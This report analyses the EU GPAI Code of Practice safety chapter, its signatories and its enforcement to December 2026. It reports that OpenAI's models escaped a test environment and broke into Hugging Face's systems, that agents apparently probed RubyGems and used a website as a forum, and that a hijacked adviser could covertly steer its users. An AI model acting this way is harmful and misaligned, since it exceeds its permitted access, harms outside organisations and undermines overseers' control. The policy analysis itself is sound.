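The EU Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* on 28 October 2026. The report covers all three Measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the Code much as a lawyer interprets a statute, through the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies the EU principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect).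 It describes how the Measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, sets priorities for implementing each one, and gives a detailed checklist for 8.1.

This method matters because the wording of 8.1 is loose. An organisation chart with four names on it might satisfy the literal text, but someone interpreting 8.1 by its purpose would also check whether those people have the authority to do the job.

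### How much the text leaves to companies

Corvane chose its own tiers, test and ten-point margin. The chapter requires it to justify those choices, but does not set a level of risk that no company may exceed. The chapter often requires measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art". The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best methods. The industry therefore helps set the standard by which the AI Office judges it.

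The "similarly safe or safer" rule also exempts some models from outside evaluation, free access for outside testers, six-monthly updates and the public summary of the Model Report. To use the rule, a company compares its new model with a reference model that it knows well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must not create materially different risk scenarios. Corvane could use the rule for a smaller, cheaper version of its model but not for a much more capable successor.

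The rule's weak point is that a model already on the market before the chapter's publication can serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's process, as long as the company has no reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable. This matters less as new models overtake those of mid-2025.

The chapter's main argument for flexibility, given in its recitals, is that nobody yet knows how best to make these models safe. A company that finds a more efficient way to achieve equal or better safety should be able to use it, and others might then adopt it. A fixed list of tests would also become outdated quickly, because a test that separates safe from dangerous models one year may be too easy the next. The recitals add that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which would be hard to achieve if every model needed the same paperwork.

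CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that companies must define their tiers in advance and so cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. This improves on earlier practice, since CSET cites assessments that found that almost the whole industry had left acceptable risk levels undefined. However, the protection is weaker than CSET suggests, because a company may still make a late change by updating its Framework, as long as it explains the change in a log and shows the AI Office the new version within five business days.

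CSET also sees drawbacks, since companies still decide how much risk is acceptable and the narrow publication rule limits outside scrutiny of that decision. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that flexibility may help the rules adapt, but warn that it invites conflicting interpretations and makes enforcement harder.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* covers one of the four specified risks. According to the research organisation's report, evaluations are difficult to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If Corvane's laboratory-planning test differs from a competitor's, the AI Office cannot easily tell whether a model scoring 44% on one is safer than a model scoring 60% on the other. The report also found that most evaluations have focused on the standard public release and that special arrangements,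 such as trusted access programmes, have received less consistent attention, although they could change the risk considerably.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the important choices include what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The paper says that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. This complaint is somewhat overstated for signatories, because the Code obliges them to track key decisions and to justify their choice of methods if the AI Office asks. But a taxonomy would still add something, because the public cannot demand such justification and companies need not record their decisions in a common format.

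The AI Office can still find a signatory's risk tiers too lax. CSET and Gardhouse and colleagues wrongly say that the Code carries a presumption of conformity. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that only harmonised standards do. On balance, the Code's flexibility is easier to defend for test methods, which change quickly, than for the reporting format and the publication rule. A common reporting format would make results comparable while still allowing test methods to change.

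### Whether the chapter suits AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues examine how well the AI Act and the Code deal with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. They consider the chapter's risk assessment comparatively comprehensive and adaptable. It requires open-ended tests that match how people will use the model, including with tools, and it lists collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. A company might therefore have to let an agent handle customer requests for an extended period and watch whether it starts pursuing its goal in harmful ways.

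Even thorough testing has limits. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. The researchers could not have anticipated all the ways customers would derail it.

Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical of the safeguards. Filters and refusals work best when a user makes one harmful request, such as asking how to build an illegal weapon, and less well when harm builds up over many steps that each look innocent. They imagine a hijacked financial or health adviser that keeps giving useful answers while gradually steering its user's beliefs. Outside evaluations at set intervals could easily miss this. They argue that restricting access to powerful models is more promising, but that it gives a provider no control over how customers with access build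 a model into agents.

The chapter is weakest on human oversight. It names loss of control as a specified risk and lists the ability to evade oversight as a source of risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little concrete guidance on how to address either. It does not discuss emergency stops or model-level oversight protocols. Its examples of safeguards include identification for agents and tools for monitoring incidents, but companies need not adopt them.

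The criticism describes the guidance fairly, but the general duties cover more than the examples. A signatory must adopt safeguards appropriate to the risks it identifies, and it must monitor its model inside its own products. If agents create an unacceptable risk of loss of control, a company cannot defend a release by pointing out that the chapter does not mention an emergency stop. But the company would have to work out for itself which safeguards are adequate, and the AI Office would have little in the text to judge them by.

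## Who signed, who refused and how the Code has been used, July 2025 to December 2026

The Code still needed official acceptance when the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that member states might approve it as early as 22 July, and that the AI Office also had to agree. The Commission and the AI Board later confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's official web page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

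On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission announced the first 26 signatories. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Companies that already had a general-purpose model on the market had to sign by then, while others could join later.

Signing carried little immediate risk because the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026. Models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

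### The companies' reasons

OpenAI had said before the announcement that it would sign. A year later, as enforcement approached, it outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Anthropic and Mistral also signed all three chapters. Microsoft said it was signing to build further trust in its models, but its vice-president for European government affairs added that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification".

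Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the Act and the Code could still slow the development and use of AI there. TechInformed reported that he was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

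The final text addresses the concerns about approvals and trade secrets, at least on paper. A signatory does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, and everyone who receives its documentation must protect trade secrets. Walker's copyright objection is stronger, because the Code requires safeguards against infringing outputs, while the Act requires only a policy to comply with copyright law.

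Meta refused to sign. On 18 July Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also sided with the European companies that had asked for a delay, and said the Code's overreach would hold back advanced models in Europe and the European businesses that wanted to build on them.

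xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety and security chapter. TechInformed reported that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". In other words, xAI accepted the chapter with ten Commitments and rejected the two with one each. For xAI, at least, the burden of safety testing was not the main obstacle.

No Chinese company was on the first list. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, were also missing from the Commission's lists in April and September 2026. They must still comply with the Act if they offer models in the EU.

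### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan did not name any measures in the statement that Kroet quoted, but the Code contains several possible examples. It makes outside testing the default, which the Act does not. It also requires companies to forecast when their models will reach a higher risk tier, promote a healthy risk culture and give copyright holders a way to complain. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention any of these steps.

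That does not make the Code unlawful, because under Article 56, the Act's obligations are the minimum for a code, which can include more. The Commission describes the Code as creating no new obligations, which is correct in the sense that Meta can refuse all of these measures and still comply with the Act by other means.

The distinction may be less clear in practice. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he has seen the regulator's approach at first hand. If he is right, the Office is judging all providers against the chapters, and a company cannot avoid the additional measures simply by declining to sign. That would make Meta's complaint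 stronger than the Code's voluntary status suggests.

Kaplan's other objection, about legal uncertainty, is weaker. The Code's wording is loose in places, but a company that refuses to sign has even less guidance. Kroet reported that signatories could expect more legal certainty and that other companies would face more inspections.

Some participants in the drafting were also lukewarm about the result. Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who took part in the working groups, told TechInformed that the text was a consensus "built under real time pressure" and a starting point that would have to evolve.

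### Changes to the list in 2026

By April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories. In September there were 21. Eight names had disappeared:

- Accexible
- AI Alignment Solutions
- Cyber Institute
- Euc Inovação Portugal
- Humane Technology
- Lawise
- re-inventa
- Virtuo Turing

One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined.

The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. One guess is that these companies never provided general-purpose models. Commission insiders told TechInformed in July 2025 that the threshold for such a model was 10^23 floating-point operations, which is a hundredth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk but still a lot of computing for a small company. The companies may also have withdrawn for other reasons.

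The changes hardly affected the Code's coverage of the most advanced models, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all stayed on the list. Of the two best-known holdouts, Meta was still absent in September and xAI was still listed for the safety chapter alone.

### From cooperation to enforcement

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce lets companies discuss the Code's looser terms with the regulator before a dispute arises. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach in the first year as very cooperative.

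The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, the AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to make changes and have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies, so the limit is 3% for any company with a turnover above EUR 500 million.

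The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model after release. The Code's safety chapter covers all of these topics. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

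A larger group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries contained little information. The Act itself requires the summary, so companies that refused to sign the Code must still publish one. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

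Companies that signed have also faced questions from the regulator. In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, had received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

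### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

The best known of these incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post.

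OpenAI did notify the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Benifei's complaint is consistent with this if OpenAI notified the office after the blog post, or if he did not know that it had.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the Act required a report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that it did. The main legal argument for that view, made in Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), is that the Act's duties may not cover a model in internal testing, because the Act excludes models still in research or prototyping. This argument would fail if one of the models was already on the market, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that OpenAI's flagship model Sol was one of the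 two involved. Herbosch considers the incident reportable.

OpenAI probably owed a report under the Code, even if the Act alone did not require one. It had signed the safety chapter, which requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches in which their models were involved. A successful attack on another company's systems seems to be a plain example. The chapter's recitals extend risk management to development "before and after" a model reaches the market. They also state that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

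Later cases were less clear. In September independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act allows to some extent because it does not make clear how severe an incident must be.

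### What studies show about signatories

Researchers have also compared companies' published documents, although none of these studies can test compliance with the Code directly.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and both are full signatories. The researchers note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores apply to frameworks that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, not to the unredacted Frameworks that the Code's signatories send to the AI Office, which outsiders may never see.

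*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, turns the Code's documentation requirements into a scoring grid. Human reviewers and an AI agent use the grid to score technical reports and model cards (short published descriptions of a model). *MÖVE* argues that without such documentation, public bodies cannot easily make an informed choice of model, and the work of assessing risk shifts from the provider to the body that adopts the model.

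The transparency chapter encourages signatories to publish their documentation but does not require it. A signatory could therefore keep its promises and complete the whole form for the AI Office, yet still score badly on this grid, which is based on public documents.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment that began at Stanford, compared signatories with other developers. Its researchers believed that EU policy had so far had minimal effect, since the Code appeared midway through their assessment and the Commission could not yet impose penalties. They found that almost all developers disclosed very little about their training data. Assessments covering the period after August 2026 will be a fairer test.

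### What the drafters asked of the Commission

In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter warned that the text alone would not be enough. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and listed what the Commission still had to do.

| Recommendation, July 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
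|---|---|
| Limit the systemic-risk duties to the most advanced models, from about 5 to 15 providers | Providers with systemic risk received additional questions in August, but Virkkunen did not name them |
| Review the chapter regularly, for example every two years | A two-year review would fall in July 2027 |
| Open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers | The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool |
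| Expand the AI Safety unit to 100 staff | Stan reported 36 staff in the unit in July 2026 |
| Set up a unit to follow technical developments | The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and presents reviews of new developments to the AI Board |

The number of providers matters because the chairs wrote the chapter for a handful of companies with large budgets. They feared that the 10^25 threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far less advanced than the leading ones, and urged the Commission to raise it or make it easier for companies to contest. The list of signatories does not show how many providers have a model with systemic risk, since many of the companies on it may have none.

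The Commission has so far offered interpretation of the Code's text. Its October 2026 report on who is responsible for risk inside a company is an example of the continuing guidance that the chairs requested between reviews. The whistleblower tool is also an advance, though the chairs had wanted more than a place to send information. They asked for anonymous communication, deadlines for replies and the same rights that whistleblowers have when they use national channels.

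Staffing is the clearest shortfall. The European unit began enforcement with about a third of the staff the chairs had recommended, and by October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its work, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The chairs had pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited experts from leading AI companies by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly.

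In November 2026 three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they wanted the Commission to enforce the Act and the Code in full, including through fines and the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results. A Model Report can include many evaluations, each with its own methods, and 36 people would struggle to repeat even a small share of them for every major developer.
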